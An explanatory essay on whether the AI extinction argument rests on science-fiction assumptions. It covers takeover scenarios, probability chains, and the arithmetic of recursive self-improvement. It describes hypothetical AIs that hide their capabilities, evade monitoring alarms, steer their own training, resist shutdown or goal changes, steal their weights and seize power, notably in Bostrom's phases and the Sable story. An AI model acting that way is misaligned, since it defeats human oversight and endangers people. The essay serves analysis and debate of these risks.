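# Whether the case for AI extinction risk depends on science-fiction assumptions, and whether AI alignment can be guaranteed

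## The classic extinction scenario and the two questions it raises

The case for AI extinction risk is that people may build machines far more capable than themselves, fail to make those machines pursue what their builders intend, and die as a result. Versions of this argument date back to the mid-twentieth century, and for much of the time since, people have debated it through one particular story.

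In the story, a research project builds an AI about as capable as a human expert. The AI starts doing AI research and improves its own design. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and within days it reaches superintelligence, meaning it clearly outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task. It hides this from its builders and then works out how to make molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical microscopic machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. The machines spread over the planet and everyone dies at once.

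Critics call this scenario science fiction because it seems to require several extremely unlikely events in a row. Defenders reply that the scenario is only an illustration and that the argument behind it assumes much less. Both sides can find support in the history.

### From Good to "AGI Ruin"

The mechanism in the classic scenario comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) began with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the passage that later writers took up, reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave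 human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good did not say in that passage how fast the explosion would be, and he described no weapon. He did remark that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, thought Good had left out the disturbing part. In *Technological Singularity*, he wrote that the kind of machine Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

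The quick takeover became the centre of the argument in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI that very quickly improves its own capabilities. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, in private, until it can take over the world. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s as part of such a plan, but who lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights that accumulate across a large community, so no single team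 gets far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky thought an AI would differ from Engelbart's team because it could rewrite the system that makes the improvements.

Near the end, Hanson summed up his opponent's view as a single AI growing "within roughly a week" from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky did not accept the summary. He expected an AI to take some number of years to reach the critical point, and he wrote the next day that the core argument did not require one-week speed and would still hold if the takeoff took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard-of. So in 2008 the scenario's best-known proponent already considered the overnight leap optional. But the slower the takeoff, the more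 the scenario depends on people failing to notice the AI, or failing to act when they do.

Hanson also questioned the weapon, pointing out how much intelligence the story assumes. A week-old machine whose only visible act had been to order a few proteins by mail would have to know how to turn them into an industry stronger than the rest of the world's.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an AI takeover scenario in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It has four phases, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary. First, researchers make a "seed AI" that becomes steadily more useful in improving itself. The AI then becomes the main force behind its own improvement. Next, it plans in secret, pretends to behave well and escapes human control if it needs to. Finally, it acts openly. Bostrom counted an AI's skill as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeded the combined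 capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

Yudkowsky gave the most vivid version in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), which is on the website of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The AI gets access to the internet, orders proteins from a commercial laboratory, and pays or persuades an unwitting person to mix them. The mixture becomes a first tiny factory, which builds self-copying machines that ride the winds, settle in human bloodstreams and strike on a timer. Losing to such a system, he wrote, looks at least as deadly as a world in which everybody "falls over dead within the same second". (In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a longer story, about a fictional AI named Sable.)

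Yudkowsky offered the protein plan as a lower bound, since a superintelligence should find a plan at least as good as any a human can think of. The plan illustrates the more general claim that a sufficiently capable system with an ordinary channel to the outside world could become independent of human infrastructure without much difficulty. Refuting the nanomachines therefore doesn't refute the general claim, but it does remove the claim's only worked example. A claim that some plan would succeed is much harder to test than a claim about proteins.

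### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

The story ends with everyone dead, but writers on "existential risk" usually have two other outcomes in mind as well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the three. Extinction is the death of every human being. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose any real say over the future. "Catastrophe" is a convenient name for all three.

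Each outcome needs its own evidence. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain how the cause reaches people on remote islands and people who depend little on modern infrastructure, and why none of them adapts. A disaster could kill billions without causing extinction. Someone who predicts irreversible collapse has to show why the survivors could never rebuild, even over centuries, which takes more than evidence of severe damage. Permanent disempowerment can happen without a disaster if institutions hand decisions to machines one at a time, but the hard part is showing that people could not take those decisions back.

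The same point holds for probabilities. The chance of catastrophe is at least as large as the chance of the likeliest ending, and at most the sum of all three. An argument that extinction has a 10% chance therefore shows that catastrophe has at least a 10% chance. The inference does not run the other way, since the whole 10% for catastrophe might consist of disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki also split the total by route. Write D for a civilisation-scale disaster that AI brings about, and Q for the chance of avoiding all three endings once D has happened. Then:

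P(catastrophe) = P(D) × (1 − Q) + P(catastrophe without D)

If, for illustration, D has a 20% chance and Q is 90%, the first term is 2%. People who agree on how dangerous AI is can still give estimates of extinction risk that differ tenfold, because they disagree about how well humanity would recover. The second term covers slow disempowerment, which the classic scenario leaves out.

### How developers train AI, and what alignment means

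Good and the debaters of 2008 wrote before today's AI methods existed. Those methods matter because nobody writes a current AI system's goals line by line.

A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers that turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. The numbers start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network and measure how badly it predicts each next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then nudges every number in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of predictions, the network has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, since all of these help it predict.

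Developers then train the network on examples of good answers, and afterwards with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the network makes many attempts at a task, people or other programs score them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For programming and mathematics, the score can come from running the code or checking the result. The same method produces agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

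Developers choose the training text, examples and scoring, but the internal procedure that earns the scores emerges from training, and developers can only partly read it. Different procedures can score equally well. For example, a system that gives true answers and one that gives whatever answers graders approve will behave the same where graders can spot falsehoods, but differently where they cannot. An AI is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend, including in situations it was not trained on, where alignment is difficult to ensure.

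Yudkowsky built much of "AGI Ruin" on that clause. Nobody can train a system by letting it try to kill everyone and then penalizing the attempt. Developers have to train it in conditions where failure is survivable, and the good behaviour must then carry over to conditions where failure is not. In the MIRI essay he called this transfer the "first critical try" and placed most of the danger there. The size of the jump depends on how gradually capabilities arrive, so the argument about training depends on the argument about speed.

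### Intelligence, goals and power

Two further ideas connect a failure of alignment to a disaster. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave both their standard form.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He allowed for some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also thought the thesis could hold even if there are objective moral truths that would motivate any fully rational being, since a system could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis is a reply to people who expect a sufficiently clever machine to become kind simply by being clever.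 It is a claim about what is possible, not about how often training produces a bad goal. Bostrom added in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that a chosen goal would be easy to install in practice.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In Bostrom's example, an AI's only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. It can't count if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own survival. It would also stop counting if its programmers gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. More sensors and computers would make the count faster and more reliable, which gives it a reason to acquire materials and energy that humans also need. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI then called itself, concluded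 that the danger comes from indifference and competition for scarce resources. It dismissed the resentful "robot rebellion" as science fiction, the same charge that critics bring against its own scenario.

Bostrom's thesis is weaker than the 'every smart AI will seek power' version people often give. He listed cases in which an agent would have reason to change its own goals, for instance to become a partner whom others can trust. An agent with reason to gain resources may also have no reason to fight for them. If it would probably lose, doing what people ask may be a better way to achieve its goal. The thesis implies a takeover only when the system is capable enough to expect to win, has goals that reach far enough into the world to make winning worthwhile, and has no constraint that rules out the attempt.

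### What exactly is in dispute

People use these materials to defend two different conclusions. The modest one is that the chance of catastrophe from advanced AI is too large to ignore. The strong one is that catastrophe, and extinction in particular, is nearly certain on the present course. Yudkowsky holds the strong one. In the MIRI essay, he wrote that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people, because almost all the difficulty is in getting the chance that everyone dies below near-certainty. He also said the problem is solvable in principle, given a century and unlimited retries.

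The conclusion that extinction is nearly certain needs stronger assumptions than the modest conclusion that there is a serious chance of it. For near-certainty, it must be almost certain that alignment fails under practically every method developers will really use, that the resulting systems are able to kill everyone and have reason to, and that nobody stops them in time. The modest conclusion needs only that no necessary step is very unlikely. If a critic shows that a necessary step has a 50% chance where defenders had assumed 99%, extinction is no longer nearly certain, but a serious chance of it may easily remain. In much of the dispute over science fiction, people use good objections to the strong claim against the modest one, or use defences of the modest claim to support the strong one.

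The first question is which of the scenario's assumptions the argument needs. For each of them, including the leap in days, the nanotechnology, the single dominant AI and the simultaneous deaths, one can ask which of the two conclusions, if either, would still follow if that assumption were false.

The second question is whether anyone could guarantee alignment, either by proof or by a proven bound on the probability of harm. Yudkowsky once set that as the standard. In 2008, as Hanson and Yudkowsky record, he described a desirable AI as one whose values were guaranteed to stay fixed through a billion successive self-modifications, and he wrote that testing was not enough to guarantee that programmers had transmitted the right values. By 2022 he said he was not asking for "provable" alignment at all. If a guarantee is out of reach, the remaining question is how much confidence weaker evidence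 can support.

On both questions, people disagree mainly about what will happen. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. About 40% of the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists about existential risk were about causes, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. Because the speakers were all guests on one show, this is better evidence about the public debate than about researchers in general.

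Yudkowsky and MIRI hold that building superintelligence by anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. A larger and looser group considers the chance serious without calling it near-certain. It includes many of the hundreds of scientists who endorsed a statement calling the risk of extinction a global priority. Sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun expect capabilities to arrive gradually and countermeasures to keep up. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) is also sceptical, based on the claim that sixty years of effort had produced no intelligence explosion. Since its publication, AI has taken on a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. Advocates of "responsible development" regard the whole subject of extinction as a distraction from nearer harms such as misinformation and lost jobs.

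Some people want mathematical proof that a powerful AI system is safe before anyone runs it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy holds that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, and Koçak and colleagues report that he compares the idea to a perpetual motion machine. Others would accept a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

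## The chain of assumptions and how its probabilities multiply

People who call the extinction scenario science fiction are often making an argument about probability. A scenario with many steps happens only if every step does, so its probability is the product of each step's probability given that the earlier steps have happened. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance. A critic therefore doesn't have to show that any single step is absurd, only that enough of them are doubtful.

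The rule behind this is a theorem that two things together are never more likely than either one alone. People often break it. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* describes the best-known example, in which a woman called Linda fits the stereotype of a feminist but not of a bank teller. People tend to judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that statistical training made little difference. Detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to be true. Yudkowsky warned his readers about this error in *Burdensome Details*, though his own protein plan is open to the same criticism.

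### Hanania's weak objections

In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, the commentator Richard Hanania argues that a prediction of doom fails if even one of the sceptics' objections is right. If there are ten objections and each has just a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

Hanania then listed eight views that didn't sound crazy to him, with probabilities he said he had just made up. He gave 35% each to AI research stagnating indefinitely and to "intelligence" not being one general thing. He gave 30% to alignment being fairly trivial, and 25% each to intelligence having diminishing returns and to AI seeking power only if someone programs it to. He gave 10% each to AI simply being benevolent, to AI finding humans worth bargaining with, and to several AIs keeping one another in check. The chance that all eight are false is about 12%. Hanania's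 own figure of 4% is the chance that AI threatens humanity *and* people can do something about it, so it is not his estimate of doom.

The 12% is less reliable than it looks. Hanania noticed that the power-seeking view might be a special case of easy alignment, and that his two views about intelligence are closely related. Counting each pair once, at the higher of its two probabilities, raises the 12% to 22%. The calculation also assumes that each view, if true, would be enough for survival on its own, and some wouldn't be. For example, Hanania wrote that AIs checking one another could create dangers for humanity as well as opportunities.

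The length of the list matters even more. At 20% each, five independent objections leave a 33% chance of doom and twenty leave about 1%. Hanania thought a finer division would help the sceptics, since he could have listed each way of solving alignment separately. But if he believes alignment has a 30% chance of being easy, the combined chance of those ways must still be 30%. A reader commented under the essay that the same method can be used in reverse, since listing enough ways AI could kill everyone and giving each a small chance makes survival look hopeless.

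Hanania also argued, without multiplying probabilities, that most science fiction predicts the future badly and that people can dismiss it without knowing where each story goes wrong. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, admitted to using much the same rule to dismiss worries about falling sperm counts and dying bees. The rule has a mixed record. It would have prevented the forced sterilizations that followed the overpopulation scare, but it also left people unprepared for Covid while the virus was still confined to China. A type of story's bad track record is a reason to start out doubtful, but the particular steps still need to be examined.

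### What the steps are

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reduced the argument to three steps. First, superhuman AI systems would probably be goal-directed. Second, their goals would probably lead to a future about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Third, they would be able to take control of the future, either rapidly or by slowly accumulating power and resources. These steps don't require nanotechnology or a leap in capability within days, though either could be one way of completing the third.

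Grace then looked for gaps, places where the argument is missing something, even if someone could supply it. One gap is that "goal-directed" is ambiguous. It can describe an agent that always does whatever best serves a fixed goal, which gives it reason to seize anything useful, potentially every resource in the universe. No real system can calculate well enough to behave like that, and buyers might not want one that came close, just as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules. "Goal-directed" could also describe an AI that works at making Walmart profitable, forecasting and planning like a good executive, without ever looking for strange routes to profit such as manipulating everybody's brains.

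Another gap in the argument is the step from a slightly wrong goal to a disastrous one. Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single component such as boredom could ruin the future. Grace answered that a face without a nose also looks terribly wrong, but image generators trained on many faces rarely leave it out. An AI that learned human values as well as these systems learn faces might come close enough to avoid disaster. She made an exception for an AI that only pretends to have the intended values, since its real ones could be almost anything.

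Some of her scenarios are out of date. In one, buyers mostly want systems that transform inputs, like the text generator GPT or the image generator DALL-E, and there is little demand for agents, but laboratories now sell agents. Her main distinction still holds, because an agent can finish a long assignment without relentlessly maximizing its goal, which is what makes almost any goal deadly.

### Carlsmith's six premises

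Estimating a probability from doubts like these requires a specific list of premises. Joseph Carlsmith set one out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. He put little weight on an extremely rapid leap, recursive self-improvement or a single AI that dominates the world. He gave each premise a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true.

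| Premise, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
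| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith found the probability for alignment difficulty the hardest to estimate. He expected a fully aligned system to be very hard to build. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and he thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. Ordinary testing would catch many failures, and companies would have reason to fear lawsuits and public anger. However, a system might hide its aims, or competition might push developers to deploy one they didn't trust. He put the probability of serious damage at 65% because he expected less responsible developers to go ahead anyway, although earlier accidents might have alarmed people into acting. The threshold for serious damage was a trillion dollars,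 or about six Hurricane Katrinas. That is still very far from the loss of all human power, so he gave that next step a probability of 40%.

The result is an estimated 5.1% probability of permanent human disempowerment, whether or not anyone dies. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Because the figures multiply, doubling any one doubles the total. If the probability that alignment is difficult rises from 40% to 80% and nothing else changes, Carlsmith's total rises from 5.1% to 10.3%. If instead the chance that the damage grows into total disempowerment falls from 40% to 10%, the total falls to 1.3%. Changing only one premise cannot raise the original total above 13%. The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than in 2021, since developers have built highly capable agents and compete to sell them. Setting both to 100% in the original estimate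 raises the total to 9.9%.

Near-certainty requires much higher probabilities for the premises. If each of the six is 90% likely, their combined probability is 53%, and reaching 95% would require an average of about 99% each. Multiplication therefore weakens the claim of near-certainty much more than the modest claim, since Carlsmith used middling probabilities and still arrived at one in twenty.

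Carlsmith put little trust in the exact figure. His low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah estimated the premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, which he then adjusted to 4%. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both men used the same six premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares (2021) agreed that the chance was at least 5% but thought that figure was much too low. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that presented the work, noted that a 5% chance of disaster means being 95% sure there won't be one, which seemed very confident to the commenter.

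### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination in an article called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". Multiplying six stages at about even odds gives roughly that number. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky made the article his standard example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, says the fallacy has three ingredients: people don't update enough as they imagine each stage succeeding, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they prefer middling probabilities.

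The failure to update is the subtlest of these. Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's guess that Silver was probably picturing the weak Trump of August in the later stages, even though a Trump who had passed the earlier ones would have been a much stronger candidate than Silver had believed.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter for AI. Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with even odds. If it is hard, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step therefore has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the actual chance of all three happening is 36.5%, nearly three times as much. Once the first step has happened, alignment is probably hard, so the second step has an 82% chance, and the third has an 89% chance once the first two have happened. Multiplying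 the first step's 50% by these conditional probabilities gives the correct answer.

Someone who prefers middling numbers and refuses on principle to give any stage a probability as high as 80% or 90% can make anything look improbable by adding stages. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, this implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Without a market to point to, those figures would have sounded overconfident.

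To guard against these problems, Carlsmith reworked his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was only a modest check, because he was already used to thinking in six premises. He also argued, fairly, that condensing an argument into fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some outcomes really do need many conditions.

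Harms brought the charge against a blogger called Bentham's Bulldog, who had listed five things that might prevent doom and given them chances of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%. The chance that all five fail is 2.6%. The blogger replied that each figure was conditional on the others failing. Harms thought he had still fallen back on vague general uncertainty at every stage, and gave an example to show that this can exaggerate a danger as easily as hide it. If someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each of the next hundred years, because 99% feels reasonable for a year they know nothing about, the chance of being wiped out within the century comes to 63%.

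Multiplying probabilities along one chain leaves out other routes to catastrophe. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith, who treats catastrophe as requiring six conditions to all hold, with Soares, who treats any one of several conditions as potentially enough. If four independent routes each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 18.5%. The 2.6% estimate from Bentham's Bulldog excludes people deliberately using AI to do terrible harm, which he put at 8%. Carlsmith called his total a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all his premises. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that the framing itself lowers estimates, because it focuses on how to avoid a catastrophe rather than how humanity could reach a state where one is extremely unlikely.

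A low product could still be right, and to rebut one, a critic has to name the figure that is too low given the earlier steps, or the route that is missing. Alexander calls the chain of doubts a reasonable answer to the basic case, but finds that it still tends to leave at least a 5–10% chance of the full nightmare within a decade. In an exchange on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the two sides argued about different claims. One participant said it seems hard to be more than 90% confident that the whole chain is false, so the risk must be in double digits. The other answered that the book was never arguing for a 10% chance of ruin.

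### Multiplying the ways to survive

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne think sceptics should have to explain how humanity will survive. *AI Survival Stories*, their paper, sets out an argument for destruction with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must expect at least one premise to fail, and the paper describes four main ways that could happen. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the dangerous research. In the alignment story, powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity. In the oversight story, some systems have goals that would lead them to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable those systems.

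Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues worked out what various imaginary people should conclude, with each figure again assuming that the earlier stories have failed:

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
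| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

"Destruction" here includes a drastic loss of population lasting thousands of years and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, so these aren't estimates of extinction alone. The estimates cover the next few thousand years.

The philosophers raise difficulties for each story. Progress might stop short of superintelligence and still leave millions of human-level AIs running much of the economy and many weapons, which they think could be dangerous enough. A ban would require rivals to give up a race they each want to win. Powerful systems might compete with people for resources and resist attempts to control them. Oversight relies on people and switches that can fail. They conclude that the strong optimist's numbers are unreasonable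 and that the risk is at least about 5%. For example, someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus saves humanity can stay below 5% only by giving alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of saving it if neither plateau does.

Hanania multiplied the chances that eight protective facts are false, and they do the same calculation with the chances that four protective layers fail. The totals differ because the lists and the numbers differ. Changing who has to justify their view helps expose a lazy assumption that things will work out, but it adds no evidence about AI.

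The long time span, however, matters a lot. A 0.1% yearly chance that oversight fails fatally builds up to 63% over a thousand years, the figure Harms reached as a joke. That figure is right only if the yearly risk stays constant. Centuries of safe operation would be some evidence that the methods work, which should lower the estimated risk for later years. Cappelen and colleagues expect new capabilities to keep renewing the danger, so their pessimism about oversight depends on AI continuing to outpace its safeguards.

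Rory Svarc's *Defending Alignment* disputes the argument that AI workers will come into serious conflict with humans because they will serve some people against others. Svarc points out that nation-states also serve some people against others, and nobody concludes from this alone that nation-states will destroy humanity. To draw that conclusion, one would want a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people in charge of them.

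Svarc makes a similar complaint about instrumental convergence. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more is always better for him, whatever the downsides. To get from "power is useful" to "AI will destroy humanity", one has to show that for a wide range of plausible goals, gaining power in ways that harm humanity is the AI's best option all things considered. Svarc finds no defence of that claim in the paper. He also finds its evidence about training weak, since one of the failures it relies on is a language model asking an unnecessary question before doing a sum.

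He doesn't show that alignment will succeed, and he calls all claims about the motives of future AI speculative, including his own. But if the moderate optimist accepted his objection and raised the probability of alignment from 50% to 90%, the chance of destruction would drop from 6.25% to 1.25%. If the pessimist also raised it to 90%, the pessimist's estimate would still be 7.3%.

### Testing one story: Sable

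*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's September 2025 book, tells a story detailed enough to test, in which a company called Galvanic builds an AI named Sable. According to the passages quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable has a long-term memory, reasons mostly in vectors (strings of numbers that aren't any human language), and shows a "parallel scaling law", meaning it thinks better the more machines it runs on at once. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to work on hard mathematics problems. A person would need fourteen thousand years to think as many words as Sable thinks vectors in that time.

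During the run, Sable develops a new way of thinking that doesn't trigger the company's alarms. It solves some of the problems in a way meant to make the next round of training strengthen the thoughts it wants to keep. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but holds back to avoid attention.

Alexander's review summarizes the rest of the story. Galvanic releases a weaker version to the public, and it still has Sable's intentions. Some copies find one another, steal Sable's full set of learned numbers, and pay for computers with stolen cryptocurrency. They recruit human helpers, sabotage rival companies, and start building robot factories and biological laboratories. Sable can't kill everyone yet because it needs people to keep the power on. Instead, it releases a virus that feels like a light cold and gives its victims, on average, twelve kinds of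 cancer a month later. Desperate for cures, governments and companies hand over enormous computing power and put AI in charge of much of the economy. Sable eventually works out how to make a smarter successor that shares its goals, becomes superintelligent, and no longer needs people. People die by direct attack or as a side effect of its industry, such as when waste heat boils the oceans.

Alexander is worried about AI and liked much of the book, but he thought this story sounded like unnecessarily dramatic science fiction. His main complaint is that the parallel scaling is an extra assumption nobody has justified, though he doesn't call it especially implausible. The assumption matters a lot because it replaces many competing AIs improving over years with a single AI that goes from safe to dangerous in an evening. He wrote that if Yudkowsky and Soares consider such a breakthrough likely,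 this is their real disagreement with more moderate people, and they should have argued for it.

Harms partly defends the story in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, his reply to another reviewer, Clara Collier. He says the story deliberately uses AIs that can't improve themselves much and don't reach vast superintelligence until well after humanity has lost control, to show that the argument doesn't depend on self-improvement or vast superintelligence. This removes one science-fiction element from the decisive part of the plot, but it doesn't answer Alexander's complaint, because a sudden jump from parallel scaling can leave developers just as unprepared as one from self-improvement.

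The retelling by AI in Context, a 40-minute video, comes closer to meeting it. In the video, Sable reasons in ordinary language tokens, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself, much like a scaled-up version of current models. The story can therefore be told without the breakthrough, which removes a weak link, but a coherent plot doesn't establish how likely the remaining links are.

### Why an improbable story can illustrate a probable claim

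Taken literally, the Sable story is almost certainly false, because the sixteen-hour run, the virus, the twelve cancers and dozens of other details would all have to happen as described. The same is true of any detailed forecast. A strong football team might have an 80% chance of winning on Saturday but only a one in several thousand chance of winning 3–1 with goals from three named players. The low probability of that exact result is no reason to doubt that the team will win.

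The general claim about AI likewise covers every story that ends in catastrophe, including those nobody has thought of. If there were a thousand such stories, at most one of which could come true, and each had a one in ten thousand chance, the chance of catastrophe would be 10%. This shows that many unlikely stories can add up to a substantial risk, but not that they do. People expect the strong team to win because of its past results, and the claim about AI also needs evidence from outside the stories, which more vivid stories can't provide.

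How much a doubt about the Sable story matters therefore depends on whether other versions share the doubtful step. Every version in which a misaligned AI seizes power needs an AI capable of seizing it, goals that make this worthwhile, and people who fail to stop it. A good reason to think any one of these is very unlikely would lower the probability of all such stories. The cancer virus is different, because a writer can replace it and keep the rest of the plot.

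The modest claim doesn't need parallel scaling, because a serious chance of catastrophe may remain even if AI improves over years and developers get several opportunities to notice trouble. But for catastrophe to be nearly certain, those opportunities would also have to fail to prevent it almost every time. Alexander suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares believe they would, and that they also expect one AI to go from harmless to frightening too fast for anyone to notice. He has argued with them about the speed before and says he still doesn't understand why they expect it.

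## Whether AI must improve itself explosively

The oldest reason for expecting one AI to surpass everyone else is Good's intelligence explosion, now usually called recursive self-improvement. AI systems already do part of the research that produces better AI, so the feedback loop behind the idea exists. People disagree about what would happen once AI did all the research. Progress might keep speeding up, or the remaining problems might get harder faster than the AI got better.

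Only the first possibility leads to the fast takeoff of the classic story, in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in days, weeks or a few months.

### The feedback loop and its arithmetic

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) study the loop with the number of computer chips held fixed, so only software improves. This leaves out the slow work of building chip factories. "Software" covers everything else, including training methods, data and the tools wrapped around a model.

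Suppose a laboratory has one AI that can replace a human researcher and writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, but the easiest ideas have been used, so the next doubling needs more papers. If it needs six, the two researchers take three months and progress slows down. If it needs only three, they take a month and a half and progress speeds up. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

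A single number, r, captures this. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. One doubling of software therefore requires 1/r doublings of that total, which multiplies the total by 2^(1/r). Each successive block of research is larger than the last by the same factor. Since twice as many AI researchers are working on it, the time changes by half that factor:

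time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before (a ratio of 2^0.25, or 1.19). If r is 1.2, each takes about 11% less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes a month, progress with r = 0.8 and r = 1.2 looks similar at first. After six months, software has doubled about four times with r = 0.8 and nine times with r = 1.2. After nine months, it has doubled about six times with r = 0.8 and 35 times with r = 1.2. With r = 0.8, progress keeps slowing, with about seven doublings in the first year and three in the second. With r = 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 9.2 months. No physical process can do that, so r has to fall at some point. Eth and Davidson expect r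 to reach zero when software reaches the limit of what fixed hardware can do, but nobody knows how far above human ability that limit is.

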